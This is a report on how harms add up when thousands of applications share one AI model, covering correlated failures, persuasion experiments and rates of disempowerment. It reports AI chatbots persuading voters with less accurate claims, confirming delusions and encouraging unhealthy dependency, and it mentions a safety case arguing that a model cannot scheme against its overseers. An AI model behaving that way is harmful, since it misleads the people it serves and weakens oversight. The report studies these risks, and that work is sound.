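# Aggregate risks from many applications built on one AI model

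## Who sees what when one model sits under thousands of applications

Aggregate risk, also called population-level risk, is the risk of harm that becomes visible or serious only when the effects of many deployments are considered together. It matters in artificial intelligence because one company, the model provider, now trains a general-purpose model and sells access to thousands of other organisations, which use it to build products such as tutoring apps and tools for sorting job applications. Each product can look acceptably safe to the people who run it while the products together do a good deal of damage, and it is far from clear that anyone can see the combined effect.

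Older kinds of AI rarely posed the problem in this form. A bank that wanted to know which loans to approve built a model for approving loans. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (2025) describes such a model and its use as effectively one thing, so whoever governed the model also governed the use. General-purpose models separated the two. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing, describes how building a narrow system required someone to define the task's boundaries, establish where the data came from and choose a behaviour to measure. An inspector could in principle review that work afterwards. An organisation that buys access to a general-purpose model can still do this work, but it no longer has to.

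### From the model to the people it affects

Six kinds of party matter. The model provider develops the model, and a cloud host runs it on servers. A deployer builds or runs an application that uses the model, and a user types requests into that application. An affected third party, such as a job applicant whose CV the application ranked, is affected by the result without having used the system. The regulator is outside this chain and knows what the others report or what it can compel them to hand over.

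One company can fill several of these roles. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT, which OpenAI develops, hosts and provides as an application. The roles can also be split between companies. Mistral developed Mistral Large and Microsoft hosted it, while Duolingo built a language-learning application on OpenAI's GPT-4.

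The EU's AI Act divides the roles in the middle of the chain differently. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) lists the Act's roles as the provider of the general-purpose model, the provider of an AI system and the deployer of that system. In EU law, a firm that builds a chatbot on someone else's model is a (downstream) provider, and the insurer that uses the chatbot is the deployer. Outside discussions of EU law, this report uses "deployer" for either kind of firm.

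Such a chain can produce a bad outcome even when no single link fails. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) follows a hypothetical message through a company's mental-health chatbot. An employee writes about feeling overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside classification service flags a crisis, and an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) writes a reply suited to a crisis. The company ends up with a formal report on someone who was briefly stressed. Apart from the classifier's false alarm, every component worked correctly on the input it received. Neumann and Singh argue that each party can usually see and control only the components it manages.

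Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) write in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that providers know their models' limitations and failure modes but not how people will use the models. Deployers, which are often smaller and less technically able, customise the models in the settings where harm occurs. Users understand their own purposes best but may not know about defects already found upstream. Firms don't share some of this knowledge because they treat it as confidential. Other knowledge doesn't exist yet, either because a firm has created a risk without realising it or because the risk arises from the interaction of two firms' components and appears only in use.

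The table below combines that account of roles with Stein and colleagues' account of who holds which data. It covers the usual case, in which a provider or its host serves the model over the internet.

| Party | Prompts | Outputs | Account identity | Application purpose | Real-world outcome | Total volume | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Those reaching its servers, within contract limits | As for prompts | The deployer's; seldom the end user's | Declared by the deployer, or guessed from traffic | Rarely | On its own servers | What people did with the answer |
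| Cloud host | Passes through its machines; customers expect confidentiality | As for prompts | Its own customers' | Seldom | No | Its own share | Traffic on other hosts |
| Deployer | Its own application's | Its own application's | Its own users' | Yes | In part, through complaints and follow-up | Its own application only | Every other application |
| User | Own | Own | Own | Own purpose | Own, in part | No | Whether others had the same experience |
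| Affected third party | No | At most the resulting decision | No | Seldom | Own case | No | Often, that a model played any part |
| Regulator | Only on demand | Only on demand | Only on demand | From filings and inquiries | From incident reports, complaints and surveys | Only if companies report it | Whatever nobody reports |

The outcome and volume columns show that the people who find out what happened don't know how often it happens elsewhere, while the company with the best count seldom learns the outcomes. Even that count is incomplete, because some contracts stop the company from storing conversations and open-weight copies run on machines it has no access to. Stein and colleagues divide the evidence along the same lines, into data on where firms integrate models, how people use applications, and incidents and impacts, and they want governments to link the three. Progress has been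 slow. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found that a few providers had published high-level anonymised usage statistics, but that disclosure overall was limited and researchers often relied on surveys, voluntary reports and public registries.

### Duty holders and safety cases

When knowledge is divided among several parties, safety law usually names a duty holder, the party that law or contract makes responsible for showing that something is safe. Under the British *Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005*, the duty holder for a production installation is its operator. For a non-production installation, such as a mobile drilling rig, it is the owner, according to the full wording in the IADC Lexicon's *Duty holder* entry. Each installation has one duty holder, which is close enough to the machinery to act on safety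 problems. AI has no such obvious candidate. Reed and colleagues, following the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, hold that accountability makes sense only where one party has both knowledge and control. They conclude that giving any single member of the chain full responsibility would make it answer for matters it neither knows about nor controls. *Regulating AI Agents* likewise warns that software providers have sometimes pushed risk management down to end users who lacked the practical means to do it.

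A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a duty holder produces to show that a system is acceptably safe. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the formal practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and quote a standard definition, which requires the case to show safety "for a given application in a given operating environment". They also stress that engineers maintain a proper safety case from early design until the system's retirement. AI developers have begun to use safety cases, though *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) calls industry adoption inconsistent.

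The definition assumes one system in one setting, which is a safe assumption for a reactor but a large one for a general-purpose model. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) argues that nobody can assess an AI system's safety properties apart from the surrounding system and its operating context, and a popular model has thousands of contexts. Developers have had trouble specifying even one. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that outside reviewers examined a Google DeepMind paper arguing that a model lacked the ability to scheme against its overseers, and found no description of what the assured "AI model" included. It might have been the language model alone, or the model plus its tools, memory and guardrails. The paper gave the setting as "internal deployment", without details of which teams would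 use the model or for what.

Deployers can draw the boundary more sharply, but this creates a different gap. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through a safety case for a company it calls RobotCorp, which uses a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5. RobotCorp assures its own configuration of the agent. It treats the supplied base agent as part of the environment, along with the internet and the law, so the case relies on the base agent without assuring it. This is sensible for RobotCorp, but if every customer of the same model did the same, thousands of safety cases could each be sound on their own terms while none of them assured the one component they all share.

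### Three forms of aggregate risk

The simplest form is accumulation, in which many small effects add up. A model that nudges people slightly toward one opinion, or very rarely gives slightly bad medical advice, may have too little effect in any single application for its deployer to care about, but the total can still be large. Ziosi and colleagues describe a related drift over time. Developers often judge a new model by its marginal risk, meaning the extra risk compared with some baseline, which may be their own last model or a competitor's. Each step can look small while the absolute level of risk climbs across the industry.

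Applications that share a model can fail at the same time, for the same reason, and in the same direction. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) explains this using ideas from portfolio theory. If each AI agent runs its own model, a fault stays local, and the faults average out as the number of agents grows. If all the agents share a model, a fault in it reaches every agent at once, and adding agents does not reduce its effect. The paper's numbers are illustrative and not calibrated to any real market, so it supports the structure of the claim but provides little evidence of its size. Stein and colleagues give a less dramatic example from recruitment, where a few AI systems screening CVs for many employers could correlate discrimination. An applicant rejected by one biased tool can apply elsewhere, but this may not help if the other employers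 use the same tool.

In the third form, dispersal, someone who means harm splits the work across several applications. For example, a fraudster might ask a writing application for a polite letter from a bank, a translation application for the Polish version and a coding application for a login page. The combination is harmful, but each deployer sees only an ordinary request and none has a record of all three.

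These forms of risk call for different evidence. An observer can in principle estimate accumulated harm by counting cases in a random sample of conversations, provided the harm shows in the text. A random sample from an ordinary week reveals little about a shared fault that has not yet caused a failure. Someone looking for dispersed misuse could read every conversation separately and find nothing wrong, because the evidence is in how the conversations are connected.

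### A fictional model with 100 million conversations a day

Suppose 5,000 applications are built on one model and each handles 20,000 conversations a day, for a total of 100 million. These figures are invented, and real applications vary enormously in size, but equal ones keep the arithmetic easy. If some harm occurs once in every 100,000 conversations, it happens 1,000 times a day across all the applications but only about once every five days in any one of them.

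A deployer would need diligence and luck to notice the harms. If they occur independently, about four in five applications have none on a given day. A deployer whose staff read 200 conversations a day, a one per cent sample, would see a harmful one about once in 500 days and would probably dismiss it as a fluke. Reading every conversation would still give a limited view, because a single application takes 5,000 days, nearly 14 years, to gather as many conversations as the model handles in one day.

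The same model can illustrate correlation. At the steady rate, each application has about 73 harms a year and the whole model has 365,000. Suppose instead that a shared fault causes all 365,000 on a single day. The annual totals are the same, but every deployer now has 73 incidents in one day, when the staff, courts or hospitals that would normally absorb them expected one or none. Each deployer may also spend hours looking for a bug in its own software.

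In a case of dispersal, one person might split a fraud into 20 harmless-looking requests and send each to a different application. Each deployer involved then has one innocuous conversation among its 20,000, so the rate of harmful conversations, which made accumulation tractable, is zero.

A hundred million conversations a day is modest by current standards. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that it had more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), and by the end of September OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put the number at 1.2 billion a week. Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, puts weekly users in February at a little over 900 million. The 1.2 billion figure may be too high, because Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*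 notes that, by OpenAI's own account, people with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once. If each weekly user had one conversation a week, 1.2 billion of them would produce about 170 million conversations a day, and the total would still pass 100 million if two in five of those users were duplicates. This estimate covers only ChatGPT and leaves out people who use OpenAI's models through other companies' products.

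The provider comes closest to seeing total usage, deployers know what their applications are for, and a regulator can compel answers from both if it knows what to ask. It is an open question whether a safety case arguing that the combined harm from all deployments is acceptably low must rest on the provider's view of total usage. Without the provider, nobody can scale 73 incidents in one application up to 365,000 across all of them. But the provider mostly sees text rather than the people harmed, and public bodies have other ways of counting harm to people. Stein and colleagues give an example from medicine, where the US Food and Drug Administration monitors the effects of drugs across the population, linked to the observations of individual doctors.

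## Small effects multiplied across millions of users

The fictional model's harms were easy to add up because each was a separate event in a separate conversation. A slight shift in the opinions or habits of a great many people is harder to total. A rough estimate multiplies three numbers:

total harm = people exposed × average effect per person × persistence

Persistence is the share of the effect that remains when it matters, which might be polling day in the case of a political opinion. Suppose 100 million people discuss an election with a chatbot, and the conversations raise support for one candidate among them by an average of 0.1 percentage points. If half of that increase lasts until the vote, the candidate gains 50,000 votes.

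The middle number, the size of the effect, is hard to measure precisely enough. An estimate of 0.1 points, give or take 0.2, would be unusually precise by the standards of social science, but multiplying it out would still give anything from 50,000 votes lost to 150,000 gained. An effect one-tenth the size takes a hundred times as many people to detect. For a choice that splits people evenly, an experiment needs about three million people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.1-point shift, if the researchers accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. Asking for people's opinions beforehand reduces the number of participants needed, but the persuasion experiments described below had tens of thousands at most.

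### Harms that an observer can count

Harm is much easier to detect when it shows in the text. Suppose an update doubles the rate of the harm that occurs once in every 100,000 of the fictional model's conversations. An observer who knows the old rate wants an 80% chance of noticing the increase, again with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

Counts of rare, independent events vary by roughly the square root of the number expected. If the observer expects B harms at the old rate, the doubling adds another B. That increase must exceed 1.645 standard deviations of the old count (√B) plus 0.84 standard deviations of the new one (√2B). Solving for B gives (1.645 + 0.84 × √2)², or about 8. Exact probabilities for such small counts give a figure closer to 9.

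The deployer of a single application, with one harm every five days, needs about 40 days of records. Someone who could pool the records of all 5,000 applications, with 1,000 harms a day between them, would need about 12 minutes of records. The same method gives the other rows of this table.

| Change to detect | Expected events needed at the old rate | One application | All 5,000 pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
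| The rate doubles | 8 | 40 days | 12 minutes |
| The rate rises by a tenth | About 640 | Nearly 9 years | 15 hours |
| The rate doubles, but the detector also flags 1 in 10,000 harmless conversations | About 770 flags | Nearly a year | 1 hour 40 minutes |

The last row is the most realistic, because nobody reads 100 million conversations a day and an automated classifier has to do the flagging. Even a classifier that catches every real case and wrongly flags only one in 10,000 harmless conversations produces ten false alarms for each real case. When the number of real cases doubles, total flags therefore rise by only 9%.

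The pooled times are too optimistic because they account only for chance variation. Chance hardly matters with this much data, but the old rate itself varies. People write different things at different times of day, and a news story or a large new customer can change the mix of conversations overnight. The provider would learn within hours that something had changed, but might need weeks to find out whether the model was responsible.

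### Harms that leave no mark in a conversation

Counting harmful conversations cannot detect a harm that isn't visible in any single conversation. Suppose a voter asks about two candidates and receives an accurate, polite answer that gives slightly more space to one of them. A reviewer could read all 100 million such conversations and pass every one, even as the average voter's preference shifted. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, argue that dependency on AI companions and the loss of skills pose a similar problem. These harms build up over months, so a fixed check of a model's outputs before release cannot find them.

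Evidence for such effects has to come from comparing people. In a randomised experiment, researchers randomly choose who talks to the model and then measure everyone's opinions. When they can't do that, they can compare existing groups, for example users who received a new version a month apart. This evidence is weaker because people who get a product early may differ from the others in other ways.

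A large provider has enough users to randomly assign millions of them to one of two versions of a model, which hardly anyone else could do. But it would still have to ask them how they voted. Academic researchers usually pay a few thousand people to take a survey, where they can measure opinion directly, and use a treatment strong enough to have a detectable effect in a sample of that size.

### How far one conversation moves people

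*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three such experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Participants in the persuasion groups rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 language models, and rated the statement again. Each model was instructed to argue for a set position on one of 707 issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

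Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, while models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. These are average shifts along the scale, so a ten-point effect could mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people changed their minds completely. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average, which somewhat eases concerns about political microtargeting. However, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Because a deployer can tell a model to use facts and evidence in a single sentence, two applications built on the same model could have quite different average effects.

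It is less clear that the persuasion depends on conversation. In the same experiments, talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) reports a contrary result from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, where long conversations and customised messages were no more persuasive than one basic argument. If that result is the better guide, a short answer matters about as much as a long discussion, and counting only political conversations greatly understates exposure.

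Most of the persuasive effect fades with time. After a month, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer follow-up, conducted in September 2026, with 2,782 people who had talked with an AI or a human persuader five to ten months earlier. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about a seventh of the original, while the humans' effect was no longer detectable. The 95% confidence interval for the remaining AI effect runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points, so using it in the formula gives a total that is uncertain by a factor of about eight.

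The human persuaders in that study included professional canvassers and debating champions competing for cash prizes, and the AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points. Its advantage seems to come from writing more, since it wrote 294 words per reply and the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the other party had lied or made things up. A deployer that waits for complaints about misleading arguments would therefore receive few.

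Changing people's opinions does not necessarily change what they do. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), 14,779 UK adults took part in two experiments in which AI models urged people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was close to zero in the first experiment and weak in the second, with only 15 and 8 versions to compare. Opinion changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it.

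This makes it risky to multiply an effect on opinion by a number of voters and call the result votes. The "average effect" has to be an effect on the outcome being estimated, and the evidence for effects on votes is thin. Futurism describes an experiment in which a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris led about one participant in 21 to change their vote choice, while a chatbot arguing for Donald Trump did so for about one in 35. Both figures are for stated intentions rather than votes cast.

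### Exposure and the 2026 elections

Every participant in these studies had agreed to have the conversation, and most were paid for it, but a campaign has to find people who will talk to its chatbot. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate the cost of doing so in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. In their two survey experiments, with 10,417 people, chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements. In the first experiment, chatbots and advertisements each raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 percentage points, of which about 5 remained five weeks later.

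The researchers then advertised a chatbot on Meta's platforms. Each conversation cost $3.68 when they offered no reward and $2.64 when they paid people a dollar to talk. Recruiting through Prolific, a site for paid survey participants, cost $2.39 per conversation. Dividing these costs by the five-point lasting effect gives $48 to $74 per persuaded voter. For a YouTube video advertisement, they used a cost of 5 cents per view and arrived at $100 per persuaded voter.

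The chatbot appears to have an advantage because Chen and colleagues assumed that it would keep its full survey effect in real life, while an advertisement would keep only 1%. Survey effects usually shrink in real life, and 1% was the lowest estimate for advertisements among the 12 experts they asked. With the median estimate, 14%, advertising costs about $7 per vote. If both effects shrink by the same proportion, advertising is about 50 to 75 times cheaper, because the survey effects are equal and showing an advertisement costs much less than a conversation.

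Some difference in the discount is reasonable, since someone who chooses to chat is paying attention and someone waiting for a video to start may not be. But Chen and colleagues found that people recruited through Prolific engaged more readily with the chatbot than people who came from Meta advertisements, so 100% is too high. Their finding about scale is more reliable. Of 8,253 people who saw the paid advertisement on Meta, 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages. At that rate, an advertisement seen by half of all American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes.

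Models have since become more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, repeated the comparison in 2025 with newer models and 19,145 participants. On the same immigration question, chatbots raised support by 20.3 percentage points and a short campaign video raised it by 13.5. Chatbots had gone from parity with the video to being about 50% more persuasive, but that doesn't make up for a fifty-fold difference in the cost of reaching someone.

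Campaigns in 2026 also sent text messages and had an AI answer voters who replied. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, texted more than 1.1 million voters and that over 10,000 replied. *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) reports that Vector Political, a firm that runs AI texting for campaigns, sent 2.5 million messages in the first half of 2026 and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations.

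Both results, like the Meta advertisement's, amount to about one conversation per hundred attempts, though the three count attempts and conversations differently. If each Wisconsin conversation had the five-point lasting effect that Chen and colleagues assumed, the whole effort gained Taylor about 500 votes in a race that was not close.

These are early attempts. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes a growing number of campaigns using such systems before the November midterms, with agents that can hold thousands of conversations a day. No measurement of their effect on votes seems to have been published in the month since. The field evidence so far matches the 2025 study's finding that getting people into the conversation is the bottleneck, at least for a campaign that must recruit them.

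### When people come to the chatbot themselves

A general-purpose chatbot has no such bottleneck. About half of American adults use chatbots, and 42% of those users search for information with them, according to Pew Research Center figures reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). That is about 55 million people. McQue also reports that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. If all 55 million asked about an election and a slight lean in the answers shifted their votes by 0.1 percentage points, about 55,000 people would change sides before any of the effect faded. Chen and colleagues' hypothetical advertisement to half the country produced about the same number of votes but cost several million dollars, whereas the chatbot's lean would cost nothing and could be unintentional.

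Nobody knows whether 0.1 points is close to the true effect. The experiments above all told the model to persuade, whereas people ordinarily ask a model to explain something. The EU lists harmful manipulation among the systemic risks that providers of the most capable models must assess, but a provider looking for an effect size to use would find many estimates for deliberate persuasion and very few for ordinary answers. The effect of repeated conversations is also unknown. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that, because the effects they measured had mostly faded after several months, the real-world consequences may depend on how often people talk to AI. Weekly conversations might renew an effect that would otherwise disappear, or people might stop being influenced after the first few.

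Sceptics can reasonably add that opposing messages cancel out. If the Harris and Trump chatbots had each reached the same number of people, most of their effects would have offset each other, leaving a net change of about one person in 50. Rival campaigns often offset each other in roughly this way. The argument is weaker when a shared model leans one way, because every application built on it may push users in the same direction. Competing models with different leans would restore some balance, provided people's choice of model had little to do with their politics.

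Benefits also add up across many users. Macdonald (2026) describes three experiments in which the political scientist Semra Sevi and colleagues offered nearly 2,900 unaffiliated voters under 35 a chatbot that explains party positions, and saw big gains in their knowledge. In Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*, people who used AI for election information reported a greater intention to vote and less hostility towards the other party than people who used their preferred source. An estimate of how AI changes elections should include these gains but count them separately from the harms, because the voters who learn something and the voters who are misled are usually different people.

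### Signs of harm in 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for more personal harms in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They used Clio, a tool for studying usage without exposing individual users. They looked for what they call disempowerment, in which a conversation leaves someone with false beliefs, gives them value judgements that aren't really their own, or leads them to act against their own values.

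A transcript seldom reveals a person's values, so the researchers mainly rated the potential for each of these, from none to severe. The potential for reality distortion is severe when the AI confirms a delusion or supplies fabricated information. For value judgements, it is severe when a user systematically hands moral decisions to the AI. For actions, it is severe when a user hands over many decisions in different parts of life. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations and another rated the rest.

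Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The rates of severe distortion potential for value judgements and actions were lower, though still above one in 10,000. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis. Sharma and colleagues calculated that, at these rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 involving severe potential for reality distortion and 300,000 involving a severely vulnerable user.

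With 1.5 million conversations, chance makes the 0.076% figure uncertain by only a few per cent of its value, and the classifier matters far more. On a test set, more than 95% of its ratings fell within one severity level of a human's, but that standard counts rating a "moderate" conversation as "severe" as agreement, and the 0.076% figure depends on the boundary between those two levels. If the classifier wrongly rated one in 2,000 ordinary conversations as severe, those errors would make up about two-thirds of the reported rate. The screening step lowers the rate, because it discards about a tenth of the conversations with a moderate or severe rating on any measure. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

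The researchers also looked for signs that the potential distortion had actually occurred. For example, a user might describe acting on a false belief, or regret sending a message that the AI had drafted. They found actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and actual distortion of actions in 0.018%, but detected no cases for value judgements. At 100 million conversations a day, these rates would mean 48,000 and 18,000 cases a day. The 0.048% figure doesn't show that most of the severe cases (0.076% of conversations) end in harm, because the researchers also looked for actual distortion in moderate cases, which are more common. They think their figures for actual harm are probably too low, since many people who act on bad advice never return to the conversation to report it.

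User ratings would not have exposed the problem either. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more approval than average, as did those in which users had come to believe something false. Users gave lower ratings mainly when they regretted what they had done.

Two features of the data limit the conclusions that the 76,000 figure can support. First, the rates vary greatly by subject. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle but in fewer than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of the traffic. A chatbot with fewer programmers among its users could have a much higher overall rate without behaving any differently. Second, the study covered only Anthropic's own Claude.ai service. A relationship-coaching application that another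 company built on the same model might have many more of these conversations, and none would be in the sample.

### Mental-health crises and the missing base rate

OpenAI published figures of a similar kind in October 2025, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. It estimated that, of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, 0.15% have a conversation with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to the chatbot. If those rates still hold among the 1.2 billion weekly users OpenAI reported this autumn, the first group contains 1.8 million people and the second 840,000.

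These rates aren't directly comparable to Anthropic's one in 300. OpenAI counted people over a week, while Sharma and colleagues counted conversations. Someone who mentions suicide in one of twenty conversations that week therefore counts fully in OpenAI's rate, but only one of their twenty conversations counts toward Anthropic's. The definitions also differ, because Anthropic's "severe vulnerability" includes crises unrelated to suicide. OpenAI also cautioned that small changes in how it measures such rare conversations can change its figures a lot.

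The larger difficulty is that both companies counted people in trouble without establishing whether chatbots caused it. In the US National Survey on Drug Use and Health, about one adult in twenty reports having had serious thoughts of suicide in the past year. A service with more than a billion users would have many such users even if it had no effect on them, and it may help some of them. Showing harm would require knowing how many would have reached the same state without the chatbot, or with a version of it that responded differently. The rise that Sharma and colleagues found in the rated conversations during 2025 is hard to interpret for the same reason. It roughly coincided with the release of new models, but people may also have grown more willing to confide in a chatbot, or a different group of users may have begun leaving ratings.

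A real effect could be large and still go unnoticed. If ChatGPT caused 1% of the 1.8 million weekly cases, that would be 18,000 people a week. By the method used for the fictional model, OpenAI would need about 62,000 cases to distinguish a 1% rise from chance, and it would have them within six hours. But it would also need to know the rate without the chatbot to within a fraction of 1%, and no survey of suicidal thoughts is nearly that precise. Randomising users between two versions of the model would remove the need to know that rate, but it would reveal only the difference between the versions, not the harm they both cause.

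## Failures shared by every application built on the same model

Unlike the harms in the previous section, which accumulate at a fairly even pace, harms from a shared fault can arrive all at once, as in the earlier example of a year's harms in a single day. A standard formula gives how much more uneven harms become when applications share a model.

Suppose each of the fictional model's 5,000 applications fails on 1% of days. On average, 50 of them fail each day, whether or not they share a model, because the average depends only on how often each application fails. Sharing a model changes how far the number that fail on a typical day is from 50.

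The spread depends on the number of applications (N), the chance that any one of them fails on a given day (p), and the correlation between the failures of any two (ρ, the Greek letter rho). A correlation of 0 means that the failures are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means that both applications always fail on the same days. Each application adds p(1 − p) to the variance of the daily total, and each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs adds another ρp(1 − p). Together they give:

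Var = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

If failures are independent, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 7, so almost every day has between 30 and 70 failures. If the correlation is 0.1, the part in square brackets grows from 1 to about 501 and the standard deviation rises to about 157. Even a correlation of 0.0002, too small to notice when comparing two applications, doubles the variance.

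No day can have fewer than zero failures, so a standard deviation of 157 around an average of 50 implies many quiet days and a few very bad ones. The formula doesn't determine how bad those days are. Suppose that on one day in 1,000 a fault in the model brings down all 5,000 applications, and that on all other days each application has an independent 0.9% chance of failing. The average is 50 and the correlation is about 0.1. Suppose instead that on one day in ten each application has an independent 10% chance of failing, and that nothing fails on the other nine. The average is still 50 and the correlation is about 0.09, but a bad day now means about 500 failures. The people who deal with the consequences could get used to days like that, but they would have no practice at dealing with a total failure that happens about once in three years.

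A deployer can't work out the correlation from its own records, because correlation is measured between applications and its records cover only one. In every version of this example, that application fails on about one day in 100, at random. The deployer may notice that many of its users ran into trouble at the same moment, but the same thing would happen if its own software were at fault.

Two deployers who compared records would learn little more. If their failures were unrelated, they would expect to fail on the same day once in 27 years, and with a correlation of 0.1, about once in two and a half years. Someone who could see all 5,000 applications would spot the days with 500 failures within a few weeks. But if the danger is that every application fails at once, once in three years, even that observer would see about 45 unremarkable failures a day until it happened. Before then, the only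 way to find evidence of the shared fault would be to test the model and trace what it depends on. Bank supervisors have a similar problem with exposures that many banks share.

### Two firms and one hiring algorithm

A shared algorithm can do harm even when it works as intended. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) studied algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. They proved that two firms can both be worse off after adopting a shared algorithm that is more accurate than their own staff.

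A small example with invented numbers shows how. Two firms each want to hire one of the same three applicants. One applicant is outstanding and the other two are equally ordinary. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available. Each firm's recruiter recognises the outstanding applicant half the time and otherwise ranks the three at random. A vendor sells an algorithm that recognises the outstanding applicant 70% of the time and otherwise ranks the three at random.

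If both firms rely on recruiters, the firm that chooses first misses the outstanding applicant a third of the time. When that happens, the other firm's recruiter ranks the two remaining applicants and misses the outstanding one a quarter of the time, so both firms miss them in 8.3% of cases. If both firms use the algorithm, they miss the outstanding applicant whenever the shared ranking puts that person last. This happens 10% of the time, because the order is random in 30% of cases and a random order puts them last in a third of those. Two recruiters miss the applicant less often because the second ranks the remaining applicants independently of the first.

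The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the outstanding applicant.

| | Rival uses its recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | 45.8% | 40.8% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 54.2% | 45.0% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it, and each ends up with a 45.0% chance instead of 45.8%. With these recruiters, both firms adopt the algorithm and end up worse off whenever it is right between 60% and 75% of the time. Below that range, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm would rather keep its recruiter, and above it, the algorithm's accuracy makes up for the lost second opinion.

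Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that such a range exists however accurate the recruiters are, provided two conditions hold. When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. The firm that chooses second must also do better when the firm that chooses first uses a less accurate ranking.

The loss in the example is less than one percentage point per firm, and it may be fairly small in general. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in a hiring market where firms take advice, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in such markets. The theorem is relevant to safety cases because neither firm could find the loss by testing the algorithm. A test at either firm would correctly show that the algorithm beats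 the recruiter.

### The same people rejected everywhere

Applicants may have more to lose than firms. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) call it systemic failure when a person gets a bad outcome from every decision-maker they deal with. They measure how far a set of systems homogenises outcomes by dividing the observed rate of systemic failure by the rate expected if failures were unrelated.

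For example, suppose three employers each wrongly reject 20% of good applicants. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three reject 0.8% of good applicants. If the actual figure is 4%, the ratio of actual to expected rejections is 5. If all three employers use one system with the same criteria, the figure is 20% and the ratio is 25. Each employer's error rate is 20% in all three cases, so an audit of any one employer would give the same result. Calculating the ratio requires tracking individual applicants across employers, and employers don't have those records.

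Bommasani and colleagues expected systems with shared components to fail the same people more often. Systems trained on the same data reliably did so on three datasets used to study algorithmic fairness, but results were mixed for systems built on the same general-purpose model. In tests with CLIP, an image model, and RoBERTa, a language model, outcomes were more alike when developers trained only a simple layer on top of the unchanged model (linear probing) than when they adjusted the model's own parameters (fine-tuning).

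These models are small by current standards, and many deployers now adapt a model by writing instructions for it. Like linear probing, instructions don't change the model's parameters. That is a reason to expect more shared failures, but the experiments didn't test whether instructions lead to them.

### Different models, similar mistakes

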